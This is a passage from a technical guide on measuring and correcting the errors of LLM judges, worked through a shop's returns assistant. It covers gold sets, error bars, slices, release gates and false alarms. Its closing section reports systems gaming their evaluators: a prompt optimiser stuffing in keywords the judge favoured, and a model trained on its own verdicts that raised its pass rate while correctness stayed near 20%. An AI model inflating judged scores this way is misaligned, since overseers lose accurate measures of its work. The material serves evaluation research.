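Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. If the difference is clear, the team shouldn't share the gold set, but sharing can still be unsafe when it isn't. In mathematics, for example, the two J values for Mistral Large were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could be chance. The models were only 0.3 points apart, but the shared gold set put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The check also needs labels from both models, which reduces the saving from sharing.

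Reusing a gold set carries the same sampling error into every score, even if the judge's error rates never change. If the judge's true sensitivity is 0.93 instead of the measured 0.90, a raw rate of 84% means a true rate of about 86%. The shop would overstate every release by the same proportion, and scoring ten releases wouldn't reveal the mistake. Some of this shared error cancels when a team compares two releases, so the team shouldn't treat their intervals as independent.

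### A statistical model of the judge's bias

Sometimes a team wants to know what causes the judge's errors as well as how large they are. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose one statistical model that estimates the quality of the tested systems and the biases of their graders at the same time. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a simple version would be

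`log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system`

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a pass to the chance of a fail. The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for a person, and the system variable is +1 for one assistant and −1 for the other. If the grader coefficient, β₁, is negative, the judge is stricter than people. A team can add reply length to check whether the judge favours long answers, or a term for each combination of grader and system to look for self-preference.

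The model is Bayesian. The team sets a range of plausible values for each coefficient beforehand, and the software uses the data to narrow it. This gives a full range for each bias, which helps when there are few labels. An extended version treats each grader as a member of a group, such as people or LLM judges, so estimates for a grader who scored only a few items draw on the rest of the group.

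In one of the paper's examples, Krippendorff's alpha between the graders was below zero, which would normally mean that they disagreed badly. Removing each grader's average strictness from the model made alpha much higher. The graders mostly agreed on which answers were better but differed in how generously they scored. A team could adjust for strictness, whereas random disagreement would call for a better rubric or judge.

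All the examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can find the kinds of bias the researchers built in. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which presents the same framework, also uses simulated examples.

Fitting the simple version to the gold set of 200 would mislead the shop. The judge and the people each passed 150 of those replies, so β₁ would be zero even though the judge got 30 replies wrong. To separate the two kinds of error, the model would have to include the human label as a predictor of the judge's verdict. With one judge and one question, sensitivity and specificity are enough for the shop. The model is more useful for a team that has several graders or suspects a specific cause of error, such as length.

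### Errors that remain with a perfect judge

Even a judge that never made a mistake would give a slightly different pass rate on another 1,000 replies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) deals with this sampling uncertainty in tests of language models. Lee and colleagues point out that Miller's framework treats the judge's labels as true, so a team needs both these error bars and the correction for the judge's mistakes.

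The basic standard error measures how much the score would vary with the choice of items. For a raw rate of 84% on 1,000 replies, it is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000), or 1.2 percentage points. This assumes that the shop drew the replies at random from the conversations it cares about. If all 1,000 came from the week after Christmas, when many people return presents, the formula would not measure how far off the score might be for the rest of the year.

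Related items make the standard error larger. Suppose the 1,000 replies come from 250 conversations with four replies each. If the assistant misunderstands the policy in one reply, it will probably repeat the mistake in the next, so four replies from one conversation contain less information than four from different customers. With a correlation of 0.5 between verdicts in the same conversation, the effective number of replies is

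`1,000 / (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5) = 400`

and the margin around the raw rate grows from 2.3 to 3.6 points. A clustered standard error makes this adjustment from the data, by adding up the deviations from the average within each conversation before squaring them. The gold set needs the same treatment if several of its replies come from one conversation.

Repeated runs can make the standard error look too small. If the judge grades every reply ten times, the shop has 10,000 verdicts but only 1,000 replies. Treating the verdicts as separate items would shrink the margin from 2.3 points to 0.7. The team should first average the ten verdicts on each reply, then calculate the standard error from the 1,000 averages. Repeated grading removes only the judge's randomness, which barely affects the shop's pass rate. Having the assistant answer each customer several times would also remove the randomness in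 its replies, but it wouldn't add any customers.

If the judge grades each reply only once, the basic formula already includes the judge's run-to-run randomness, so the shop shouldn't add it again.

Fiedler uses the bootstrap instead of deriving a separate formula for each case. The shop's computer would draw 1,000 replies at random from the test set, allowing repeats, draw 200 from the gold set in the same way, and calculate the corrected rate. It would repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results would form the interval. If replies in the same conversation are related, the computer would draw whole conversations instead of single replies. The bootstrap doesn't make up for a small gold set, because it can only reuse the failures that the set contains.

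Whichever method a team uses, Fiedler recommends stating which sources of randomness the interval covers. The shop could write:

> The corrected pass rate is 90% (95% interval 82% to 99%), estimated with the Rogan–Gladen correction from 1,000 judged replies and a gold set of 200. The interval accounts for the uncertainty from sampling both the replies and the gold items. It assumes that the replies are unrelated to each other, that the human labels are correct, and that the judge has the same error rates in both sets.

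The assumption that the labels are correct is easy to overlook. If a labeller's errors had lowered the measured specificity from 0.70 to 0.61, as in the earlier example, the corrected rate would be 88% instead of 90%, and the interval would not account for those errors.

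## Reporting by slice and reading the failing traces

The shop's score, corrected or not, is an average across all customers, and the assistant may serve some much better than others. Of the 1,000 replies, 900 are in English and 100 in Spanish. The judge passes 774 of the English replies (86%) and 66 of the Spanish ones (66%). The average is 84% because most replies are in English, so a manager who sees only that number won't learn that a third of the Spanish replies failed.

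The average also moves when the mix of customers changes. If a fifth of next month's replies were in Spanish instead of a tenth, the overall rate would drop to 82% even if neither language's rate changed.

The judge's error rates may also differ between the two languages. In the gold set of 200, people marked 40 English replies and 10 Spanish ones as failures. The judge caught 30 of the 40 but only 5 of the 10. Its sensitivity was 0.90 in both languages. The table shows the results of correcting each slice for the judge's errors.

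| Slice | Replies | Raw pass rate | Failures caught in gold set | Corrected with pooled error rates | Corrected with the slice's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 86% | 30 of 40 | 93% | 94% |
| Spanish | 100 | 66% | 5 of 10 | 60% | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 84% | 35 of 50 | 90% | 88% |

The choice of error rates hardly matters for English, which supplied most of the gold set, but it changes the Spanish rate by 20 points. The overall rate changes by less than two points, so the problem would be easy to miss there.

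### How little ten failures establish

The 40% is no more trustworthy than the 60%. The judge caught 5 of 10 Spanish failures, so the 95% Wilson interval for its Spanish specificity runs from 0.24 to 0.76. At a specificity of 0.76 the corrected Spanish rate would be 64%, and below 0.34 it would be negative. Even if the judge were equally good at catching failures in both languages, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven.

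The shop can't conclude that its judge is worse at Spanish or that the pooled rates are safe to use. At two minutes each, a Spanish speaker who knows the returns policy could label all 100 Spanish replies in under three and a half hours. The team would then know the human pass rate for those replies without any correction, and would have perhaps 40 to 60 failures to measure the judge against.

### Evidence that judges err differently by slice

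*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human annotators on 242 customer-service conversations, about half from retail and half from telecom. It averaged the human scores and each judge's scores on ten measures, such as how efficiently the agent used its turns. The correlation between the human and judge averages was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5 in retail, but 0.30 and 0.59 in telecom.

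One measure inflates the retail correlations. It counts turns and reaches 2.5, while the others lie between 0 and 1, and an outlier like this can dominate a correlation. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published averages are 0.70 and 0.76 in retail and 0.43 and 0.44 in telecom. The judges' scores still tracked people's scores more closely in retail, but the gap is smaller than the headline figures suggest. Because all of these scores are averages, the study can't show how often a judge was right about a single conversation.

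Human graders and the judges disagreed most over irreversible actions such as cancellations. The score is the share of these actions that the agent took only after the customer had confirmed them. In telecom, the human graders' score was 0.99 and the judges' scores were about 0.2. In retail, the human score was 0.69 and the judges' were 0.51 and 0.43. A high score means safe behaviour by Singh and colleagues' own definition, so the judges were stricter about safety, although the paper describes the humans as stricter. Singh and colleagues suspect that the judges sometimes penalised an agent for correctly passing a risky case to a human. If so, a clearer rubric might remove much of the gap.

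A human audit of a benchmark on research misconduct gives better evidence because it compares individual verdicts. In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) asked 16 models for help with misconduct in four phrasings, from "most overt" to "most covert", and added a harmless version of each request. The main judge, GPT-5.5, decided whether the model had refused. Three people labelled about 200 responses for each phrasing.

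| Phrasing | Judge agreed with human majority | Kappa | All three people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 87.5% | 0.62 | 79.5% |
| Overt | 93.0% | 0.86 | 92.5% |
| Covert | 77.7% | 0.55 | 77.2% |
| Most covert | 96.5% | 0.91 | 94.0% |
| Harmless | 99.0% | 0.87 | 98.0% |
| All | 90.8% | 0.86 | 88.3% |

The "covert" slice was the hardest and "most covert" was one of the easiest, contrary to what the names suggest. The covert requests tend to ask for advice, which a model can partly give, while the most covert ones ask for a finished piece of text. That may be why people also disagreed most about the covert requests. The judge's low agreement there is therefore partly due to an unclear question, and a better judge model might not help much.

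The overall kappa of 0.86 is also higher than the five slices' average of 0.76. Refusal rates differ greatly between phrasings, so pooling the phrasings lowers chance agreement and raises kappa. The judge can do much worse on one slice even when the pooled kappa is good.

The rate of missing verdicts also varied by slice. The second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, returned no valid verdict on 7% of the most covert responses, compared with about 3% of the overt ones.

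Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested something close to the shop's use of pooled error rates for Spanish. Their judges gave each answer a probability of being correct. The researchers fitted a formula to adjust these probabilities in one domain, such as mathematics, then applied it in another, such as summarisation. They tried 1,176 such transfers across 13 judges, eight domains and two models that wrote the answers. In the main set of 448, the borrowed formula made the probabilities less accurate 34% of the time. A formula fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new domain did so 9% of the time.

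That comparison overstates the benefit of the 16 labels, because it uses two different kinds of formula. When the formula was the same, using the slice's own labels instead of a borrowed correction cut the rate of harm from 34% to 12% for one formula and from 13% to 9% for the other. A few labels from the slice still worked better than a correction borrowed from elsewhere, though most of the judges were small open models and nearly all the labels came from fixed rules rather than people. But the labels were used only to fit one or two numbers to a judge's stated confidence, and sixteen Spanish labels would be too few to measure how many failures the shop's judge misses.

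In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had models grade professional translations of the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Average scores on a five-point scale differed by about half a point between languages and were higher in languages with less training text, such as Hindi and Hebrew. With a single pass mark for all languages, the share of answers that GPT-4.1 mini accepted differed by 14 to 20 percentage points. For some reward models, which are trained to output a score directly, the gap reached 43 points. Testing only whether a judge picks the better of two answers would miss this, because a judge that scores every Hindi answer too high can still rank Hindi answers correctly.

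English and Spanish were both among the languages scored most strictly, so the study gives no particular reason to expect the gap in the shop's example. A shop with Hindi-speaking customers has more reason to worry and is unlikely to find the answer in published work. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found only 33 relevant papers in a large archive of language-technology research, and reports that researchers working with less common languages often lack adequate human checks of the judge.

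### Choosing slices before seeing the results

A slice is useful if the assistant or the judge might do worse on it, or if mistakes there would do more harm. For the shop, useful slices would include language, opened goods, simple questions about deadlines, and long conversations. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that people should be able to define the slices that matter for their own use instead of accepting a fixed set. The returns manager will know of slices that developers might not think of, such as presents bought by somebody else.

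The team should write down the list of slices before it runs the judge. Anyone who sees the results first can find a bad-looking slice in almost any data, or leave out an embarrassing one.

Slices should depend on the customer's request, not on the assistant's reply. "Replies that promise a refund" is a useful group to read, but if a new version promises fewer refunds, the group would contain different customers. The team also has to check how it assigns the slice labels. In a small test by Zhou and colleagues, a standard language detector labelled 44% of prompts that mixed English and Hindi as English.

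### Minimum counts

The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) treats a survey percentage as too unreliable to publish if it is based on fewer than 30 people or its 95% confidence interval is at least 30 percentage points wide, according to its *Reliability of Estimates*. It also withholds some percentages with narrower intervals if the interval is wide compared with the percentage itself. If people in the sample resemble each other, the minimum of 30 also applies to the effective sample size.

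The shop could publish its Spanish pass rate of 66% under these rules, since the interval is about 19 points wide. But if the 100 replies came from 25 conversations and were as closely related as in the earlier example, they would provide only as much information as about 40 independent replies. The interval would then be about 31 points wide, and NCHS would withhold the figure. The judge's specificity would just qualify for publication in English, where it is based on 40 failures, but not in Spanish, where it is based on ten.

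*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) sets a lower minimum for evalstats, a software package for analysing evaluations. The package reports no statistics with fewer than 15 items or, if it is correcting a judge's scores, fewer than 15 human labels. The methods have no guarantees below these minimums, and even 16 labels aren't necessarily enough.

The shop could adopt the NCHS rule and print plain counts ("5 of 10") for slices that don't meet it. It shouldn't drop small slices from the report, since readers would assume that nobody had a problem there.

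### Why the worst slice looks bad

Suppose the shop divides its 1,000 replies into 20 slices of 50, and the judge's long-run pass rate is 84% in every slice. The lowest pass rate among the slices would still average about 74%, and it would be 72% or less more than a third of the time. A team that always investigates its worst slice would spend much of its time investigating chance variation. That slice's pass rate would usually rise the following month, whatever the team had done.

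One remedy is to widen the intervals. For 20 slices, the Bonferroni correction replaces each 95% interval with a 99.75% interval, which increases the margin from about 10 points to 16. Another is to shuffle the slice labels among the replies several thousand times and record the lowest slice rate each time. If the real worst slice's rate is lower than 95% of these, chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 equal slices, that rate would have to be about 66% or lower. If the slices differ in size, the team should compare how many standard errors each one lies below the average. *JudgeCalibrationKit*, an open-source package for comparing judges with human ratings, similarly calculates its worst-slice interval for the minimum across all eligible slices, not only for the slice that happened to look worst.

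The most convincing check is to test the worst slice on new data. The team can treat the first result as a suspicion, collect another 100 replies of the same kind, and report only the new result.

The Spanish pass rate would still differ significantly from the average after any of these corrections, because it is 18 points lower, or nearly five standard errors. But the judge's verdicts can differ between languages even if the replies are equally good. For example, if people would pass 90% of replies in both languages, but the judge passed only 70% of the good Spanish replies (a sensitivity of 0.70) and half of the bad ones (a specificity of 0.50), the raw Spanish pass rate would be 68%, close to what the shop saw. A sensitivity of 0.70 is barely compatible with the gold set, where the judge passed 18 of the 20 good Spanish replies. Because a judge's errors can produce such a gap, Arawjo warns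 researchers never to run significance tests directly on its raw scores.

### What a trace must contain

A slice shows where the failures are, and the traces show what went wrong. Each trace should hold everything a reader needs to repeat the judge's work:

| Stored field | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Item and conversation numbers, slice labels | Related replies and mislabelled slices |
| Full conversation and policy version | Missing messages, outdated policy |
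| The assistant's complete reply, with any order records it looked up | What the assistant knew and did |
| Judge prompt as sent | Whether the judge had the same information |
| Judge model and settings | An unexpected judge or fallback |
| Raw judge reply and the reason it ended | Verdicts cut off by a token limit |
| Parsed verdict | Parser mistakes |
| Errors, retries and use of stored verdicts | Failed calls and verdicts reused from an earlier run |
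| Human label and reason, if there is one | Judge errors |

Inspect saves most of this automatically. According to *inspect_ai.event* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the record of each model call includes the model, its role, the input messages, the settings, the output, the number of retries, any error and whether the reply came from a cache. UK AISI notes that Inspect keeps a judge's reply even when it finds no verdict in it. The `samples_df()` function, described in UK AISI's *Log Dataframes*, turns logs into a table with one row per item, including its metadata and scores. If the shop stores language and request type as metadata, it can calculate the pass rate for every slice from that table.

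The team can't reliably recreate a missing judge reply by grading the item again. Traces from a support desk contain names and addresses, which the shop should remove before sharing the traces.

### Reading the passes as well as the failures

If the team reads only the 160 replies that the judge failed, it will miss the bad replies that the judge passed. At the estimated error rates, about 30 of the 840 passed replies are bad and contain false promises that nobody has caught, while about 90 of the 160 failed replies are good.

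A random sample of passes would contain only about one undeserved pass in every 28. The Spanish passes are a better place to look, because about 12 of the 66 would be undeserved at the pooled error rates and about 30 at the Spanish rates. Customer complaints are also worth checking, as are replies that a second judge fails. None of these hand-picked replies should count toward an overall rate.

Readers should see passes and fails mixed together, without the verdicts, for the same reason that labellers should. They should also count what they find. The UK AI Security Institute told AI agents to call a tool on every turn, then reviewed the transcripts and found that two of the agents did so less than half the time. Someone reading a handful of transcripts might have noticed a missing tool call but not how common it was.

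### Why the judge's explanation is only a lead

The judge's explanation is short and usually sounds sensible, but it is no substitute for reading the conversation. The reader can check some of its claims. For example, a claim that the policy excludes opened headphones can be checked against the policy in the prompt, and a claim that the reply never mentions the exclusion can be checked against the reply.

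The explanation can't prove why the judge reached its verdict, because a language model generates it as text, like the rest of its answer, and keeps no log of causes to report. A judge that favours long replies is more likely to write that a reply was thorough than that it passed because of its length. If the verdict comes first in the judge's output, the explanation can't have influenced it. Even when the explanation comes first, different runs can produce different explanations for the same verdict, as the earlier study of reasoning stability found.

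The team can test a judge's explanation by changing the detail it cites. Suppose the judge fails a reply for omitting the exception for opened goods. The team adds the exception to a copy, changes nothing else, and has the judge grade both versions several times. If the copy still fails, the omission was at most one of several reasons for the failure. The test takes a few minutes, so it is worth running when an explanation keeps coming up and the team is about to act on it.

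### Sorting the errors

A fail can mean that the assistant or the judge made a mistake, that the criterion was unclear, or that the test item was broken. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce research results. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after the team fixed these problems and gave it a less restrictive set of tools and instructions, so not all of the gain came from better grading and tasks.

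The shop could sort each trace like this:

1. Read the conversation, the policy and the reply, and decide on a verdict before looking at the judge's.
2. Check the test item. If the policy is out of date, a message is missing or the pipeline cut off the reply, record a bad test item and stop.
3. If the verdict depends on how you read the criterion, ask a second person who knows the policy. If the two of you disagree and the wording supports both, record an unclear criterion and stop.
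4. If the reply breaks the criterion, record a system fault, whatever the judge decided.
5. If the judge's verdict differs from yours, record a judge fault. Compare the prompt as sent, the raw reply and the parsed verdict to find where it went wrong.
6. Write one sentence on the cause, and group traces with the same cause.

The test item comes first because the later steps make no sense if the item is wrong. Anthropic describes tasks in another benchmark where the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grading required agents to exceed it. An agent that followed the instructions failed, and anyone who read the verdict first would have blamed the agent.

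One trace can contain two faults. If the judge passes the reply that promises a refund for opened headphones, both the assistant and the judge have made a mistake. The team may then find, by reading the prompt as sent, that the judge never received the message in which the customer mentions opening the box. In that case the team needs to change the setting that left out the conversation, because rewording the rubric would not help.

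Suppose the team reads a random 40 of the 160 flagged replies and finds 16 system faults, 21 judge faults, two unclear criteria and one bad item. In 12 of the 21 judge faults, the judge counted the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. Adding a sentence to the criterion might fix all 12. If the pattern holds for all 160 replies, about 48 of them failed because of this error, and the fix would raise the raw pass rate from 84% to nearly 89% with no change in the assistant. The team would have to regrade last month's replies with the new prompt before comparing the two months.

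Repairs to the test set can mislead in a similar way. If the team finds eight items with an outdated policy among the fails and deletes them, the pass rate rises to 84.7%. But other replies may have passed only because their items contain the same outdated policy, and those items are still in the set. When the team finds a fault in one item, it should search all 1,000 items for it and correct or remove every affected one, including those that passed.

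## Using the judge in a release gate

A release gate applies a rule to a candidate's score to decide whether the candidate can be released, so the decision depends on the rule as much as on the candidate. Suppose the 1,000 replies with 840 passes come from a new version of the shop's assistant, and the shop has to decide whether this candidate may replace the current release.

### Four kinds of gate

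| Gate | When it fits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold, such as 85% agreement with the policy | A first release, or a minimum set by a contract | The judge's errors shift the score directly |
| No worse than the current release | Routine updates to an assistant already in use | Many small drops can add up |
| No failure on a fixed set of severe cases | Mistakes so harmful that one is too many | A clean result on a few cases proves little |
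| Human review of changed verdicts | Close comparisons and costly mistakes | Errors the judge made on both versions stay hidden |

Teams can combine several kinds of checks. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes the gates for Dash, Dropbox's workplace assistant. A change can't go ahead if Dash's answers leave out source citations. Measures such as the accuracy of the retrieved sources have a numerical threshold, while scores for tone and formatting only appear on a dashboard. The team tests every proposed code change on about 150 questions and gets results in under ten minutes. It runs larger test sets with stricter thresholds before release and samples live traffic afterwards.

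The shop's set of severe cases might hold 20 messages where a wrong answer costs money, such as the one about the opened headphones. The judge wrongly fails 10% of good replies, so if those errors were independent, a flawless assistant would pass all 20 only about 12% of the time. So somebody has to read each fail before it blocks a release. A clean run is also weak evidence, because an assistant that answers all 20 correctly could still be getting up to 14% of such messages wrong.

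### One threshold, three answers

Suppose the shop requires at least 85% of replies to agree with the policy. The raw pass rate of 84% fails and the corrected rate of 90% passes. But the interval around the corrected rate runs from 82% to 99%, which includes 85%, so the shop can't tell from it whether the replies meet the requirement.

The raw result is the easiest to dismiss because it compares the judge's pass rate with a standard meant for human verdicts. An assistant with a true pass rate of exactly 85% would get a raw rate of 81% from this judge. The corrected rate can be compared with that standard, but the true rate could still be 83%.

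A better rule passes the candidate if the whole interval is above 85%, fails it if the whole interval is below 85%, and otherwise holds it while the team collects more evidence. The team should also decide beforehand what to do if the evidence stays inconclusive. Keeping the current release is the safer default when a wrong reply can promise a refund.

Having the judge grade more replies would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the gold set. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad items first, then using the judge's estimated error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels between good and bad items. But even with the best division, the shop would need about 1,000 gold labels before a corrected rate of 90% cleared the threshold, which is enough for people to have graded the whole test set.

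It is much cheaper to have people grade 300 random replies from the candidate. If 270 pass, the confidence interval for the pass rate is 86% to 93%, and the candidate meets the standard without the judge's scores. The team should fix the number of labels in advance, because if it checked the interval after every 20 labels and stopped at the first favourable result, it would approve too many weak releases.

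### Comparing the candidate with the current release

The current release passes 860 of the same 1,000 items:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current release passes | 800 | 60 | 860 |
| Current release fails | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test, which is for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 100 items whose verdicts changed. If the two releases were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the 60–40 split is from an even one:

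`chi-squared = (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0`

This gives a p-value of 0.046. Calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives 0.057. Ignoring the pairing, as if the two releases had answered different customers, would give 0.21, because differences between easy and hard messages would then count as noise.

A gate that blocks releases when p is below 0.05 would therefore block this candidate with one version of the test and approve it with the other. A worse candidate is also more likely to pass such a gate when the test set is small. With only 100 items, if six results get worse and four get better, the p-value is 0.75, and the candidate would pass because the team tested it on too few items.

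A better rule is to set the largest drop the shop would accept and pass a candidate only if the interval rules out anything larger. Here the drop is two points, with a 95% interval from about zero to four, so the candidate would fail a three-point limit. The shop should also occasionally compare a candidate with an older release, since ten releases that each lose one point could all pass.

The judge's inconsistency may have caused some of the 100 changes. When the shop had the judge grade identical replies twice, 38 verdicts changed. These random changes don't favour either release, but they make a real difference between the releases harder to detect.

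People can also review the changed items. Reading both replies to each of the 100 messages takes under seven hours at two minutes per reply, and the reviewers shouldn't know which release produced each reply. They should also read some of the other 900 items, because the judge may have passed both replies to a message when only one was correct.

### When the judge's errors cancel

The judge's errors cancel when it makes the same mistake on both replies to a message. If it counts the 30 days from the order date and fails both replies, the item isn't among the 100. Across many items, equal sensitivity and specificity on both releases are enough. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that the judge then gets the direction of the difference right on average but multiplies its size by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.60 for the shop's judge. A judged drop of two points therefore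 means a true drop of 3.3, and a limit of three points on the true drop becomes 1.8 on the judge's scale.

If the error rates differ between releases, two more terms come in:

`judged difference = (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1) × true difference + change in sensitivity × new true rate − change in specificity × (1 − new true rate)`

Suppose both releases are right 93% of the time, but the candidate's phrasing lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.88. That alone would reduce the candidate's score by about two points. A gold set with 150 good replies is far too small to detect such a change in sensitivity.

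Li measured how much this matters for coding agents by comparing three judges' verdicts with software test results on 250 programming tasks, using 20 pairs of versions, mostly successive releases. The judges and the tests led to different release decisions in 11 of the 60 cases (20 pairs for each judge). In eight of these, the judge's interval showed an improvement that the tests didn't establish, and in the other three the judge missed an improvement that the tests did establish. Simulated judges with equal error rates for every version disagreed with the tests even more often, so this count alone isn't evidence of bias.

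More worryingly, the judges accepted wrong code more often when it came from a more capable agent, with a gap of 21 to 26 points between the stronger and weaker halves of the 35 agents. A gate with this bias would tend to favour upgrades. In one comparison, the share of tasks solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, but two judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. These judges saw only the code, without test results, so they had a harder task than the shop's judge. But Li also found a judge that reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that didn't affect the benchmark's score.

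A judge is least reliable when it compares agents of similar quality. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared a judge's ranking of 25 customer-service agent set-ups with checks of whether each task had succeeded. The judge preferred the worse agent in under 1% of pairs whose success rates were far apart, but in 27 of 87 pairs (31%) whose rates were within ten percentage points. Leaving pairs unranked when the gap was within sampling noise cut the error rate to 14.8% of the pairs still ranked. The shop's two releases are probably close enough for this to matter.

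Correcting the candidate's score with the judge's error rates on the current release raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points in Li's data. Fiedler's shared gold set had already suggested that this correction doesn't work. Li recommends having people label both versions' outputs on the same random sample of tasks, and using the judge's verdicts only to narrow the interval. With 80 labelled coding tasks, the verdicts narrowed it by just 5%.

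### When failures are rare

Suppose the shop also wants to know how often its assistant reveals another customer's address. Of 10,000 replies, 50 do. A judge catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good replies | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 flags (18%) are real, although the judge classifies 98% of all replies correctly. The false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.45% for half of the flags to be real.

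A gate based on the number of flags would mostly measure false alarms. If a new release leaked twice as many addresses, the count would rise from 244 to 288. Two batches of different replies of equal quality could differ by 44 flags by chance, because the standard deviation of the gap is about 22. For rare failures, the gate should count only the flags that a person has confirmed. Checking 244 flagged replies takes one person about a day.

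### How MagicSchool reduced its false alarms

MagicSchool had this problem on a much larger scale. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 evaluators, each an LLM judge that looks for one kind of failure in the company's AI tools for schools, such as factual errors, excessive praise or cut-off answers. When the vendor upgraded the judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product hadn't changed. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures collected over six months and confirmed only 6% of them.

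The company made three changes. It now runs the same judge up to five times on an output and flags the output only if every run fails it. It stops once a run passes the output, so most outputs still need about one call. It also chose a judge model separately for each evaluator and softened most of the rubrics. Ten now require the failure to be unambiguous, and six require it to dominate the response. In 11, a single checklist item no longer triggers a fail. For example, the old rubric for excessive praise failed a response with three phrases of praise in a short span. The new one fails a response only if it has at least five and the praise crowds out the educational content.

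On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the changes reduced flags from 4,002 to 88, while the real failures among them rose from 24 to 43. Precision (the share of flags that are real failures) therefore rose from 0.6% to 49%. The development records partly show what each change contributed. For three evaluators, going from one run to three with the old rubric reduced flags by about 40%. Five evaluators still use a single run, so their improvement came entirely from the rubric and the choice of model.

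Softer rubrics could also make the judges miss serious failures. To check, the team wrote 570 synthetic cases with severe, unmistakable failures, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator, and people reviewed every one. The final evaluators caught all of them, up from a catch rate that ranged from 73% to 100% before the changes. The team also used the cases to screen out bad revisions, rejecting one new safety rubric because it passed a reply that answered a student's academic question but ignored clear signs of distress in the same message.

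The 100% result comes from only 12 cases, so it is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. The team also dropped borderline cases and, for most evaluators, cases on which people and LLM judges disagreed. This removed some of the failures a judge would be most likely to miss. Nobody labelled the test cases that the evaluators didn't flag, so the share of ordinary failures the evaluators now miss is unknown.

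The precision figures have weaknesses too. The team chose the final settings using the same 2,482 cases, so results on new cases may be worse. It also checked the 4,002 old flags partly with fixed rules but the 88 new flags entirely by hand, which may explain some of the rise in real failures. The reduction in false alarms is far too large to be explained by these problems, but the exact 49% may not hold in production.

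These evaluators feed a queue for analysts and don't block anything. Rohlfs and colleagues warn that the unanimous rule would be wrong for live moderation, where one lenient run could let a harmful message through.

### Whether a judge may block a release alone

Kulkarni and colleagues argue for automatic blocking. Many of Dropbox's regressions came from small edits to prompts, and changing a single word could ruin citation accuracy. People who read a few answers didn't reliably catch the regressions, and product managers and engineers disagreed about what was good enough. An automatic gate applies the same rule to every change. Even so, engineers at Dropbox review 5–10% of the main test suite by hand for each release.

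Others want the judge only to advise. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) argues from experience with automated prompt improvement that fixed checks in code should be able to overrule a judge's approval, but the judge should never overrule those checks. ForgeJudge's *LLM-as-judge calibration* is stricter about code, letting test runs decide the result and the judge score only qualities such as style and clarity. In banking, *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) describes a six-stage release gate that includes a panel of judges, human investigators and code checks. For loosely defined writing tasks, it favors comparison with the current model over absolute scores.

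The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are often talking about different criteria. Code can be tested, and a missing citation is easy to verify. Much of what the shop needs to check can't be tested or easily verified, so if the judge could never block a release, only human reviewers could block one for failing those checks.

It makes sense to treat blocking and approving a release differently. If the judge wrongly blocks a release, the shop loses a few hours while somebody reads the failed replies, but if it wrongly approves one, customers get false promises. So the judge can block a release until a person has checked it, but it shouldn't approve one alone. The shop should also let only a few checks block a release automatically. With ten independent checks that each block 5% of good releases, about 40% of good releases would be blocked, and people would soon start overriding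 the gate without reading the failed replies.

### Tuning to the judge

A gate can also lead developers to revise the assistant's prompt until the judge's score clears 85%. They will keep every revision that raises the score, even if it doesn't improve the replies. Chance also inflates the best score among many prompts, just as it does when a team tries many judge prompts on one gold set.

Wahi gives an example from contract compliance checks. An automated optimiser found that the judge favoured explanations with certain keywords, and rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same. Wahi's test suites have only 9 to 100 cases, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

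Zhou produced the effect in a controlled experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those verdicts. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The judge's scores didn't inflate when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, so training on the judge's verdicts caused the inflation.

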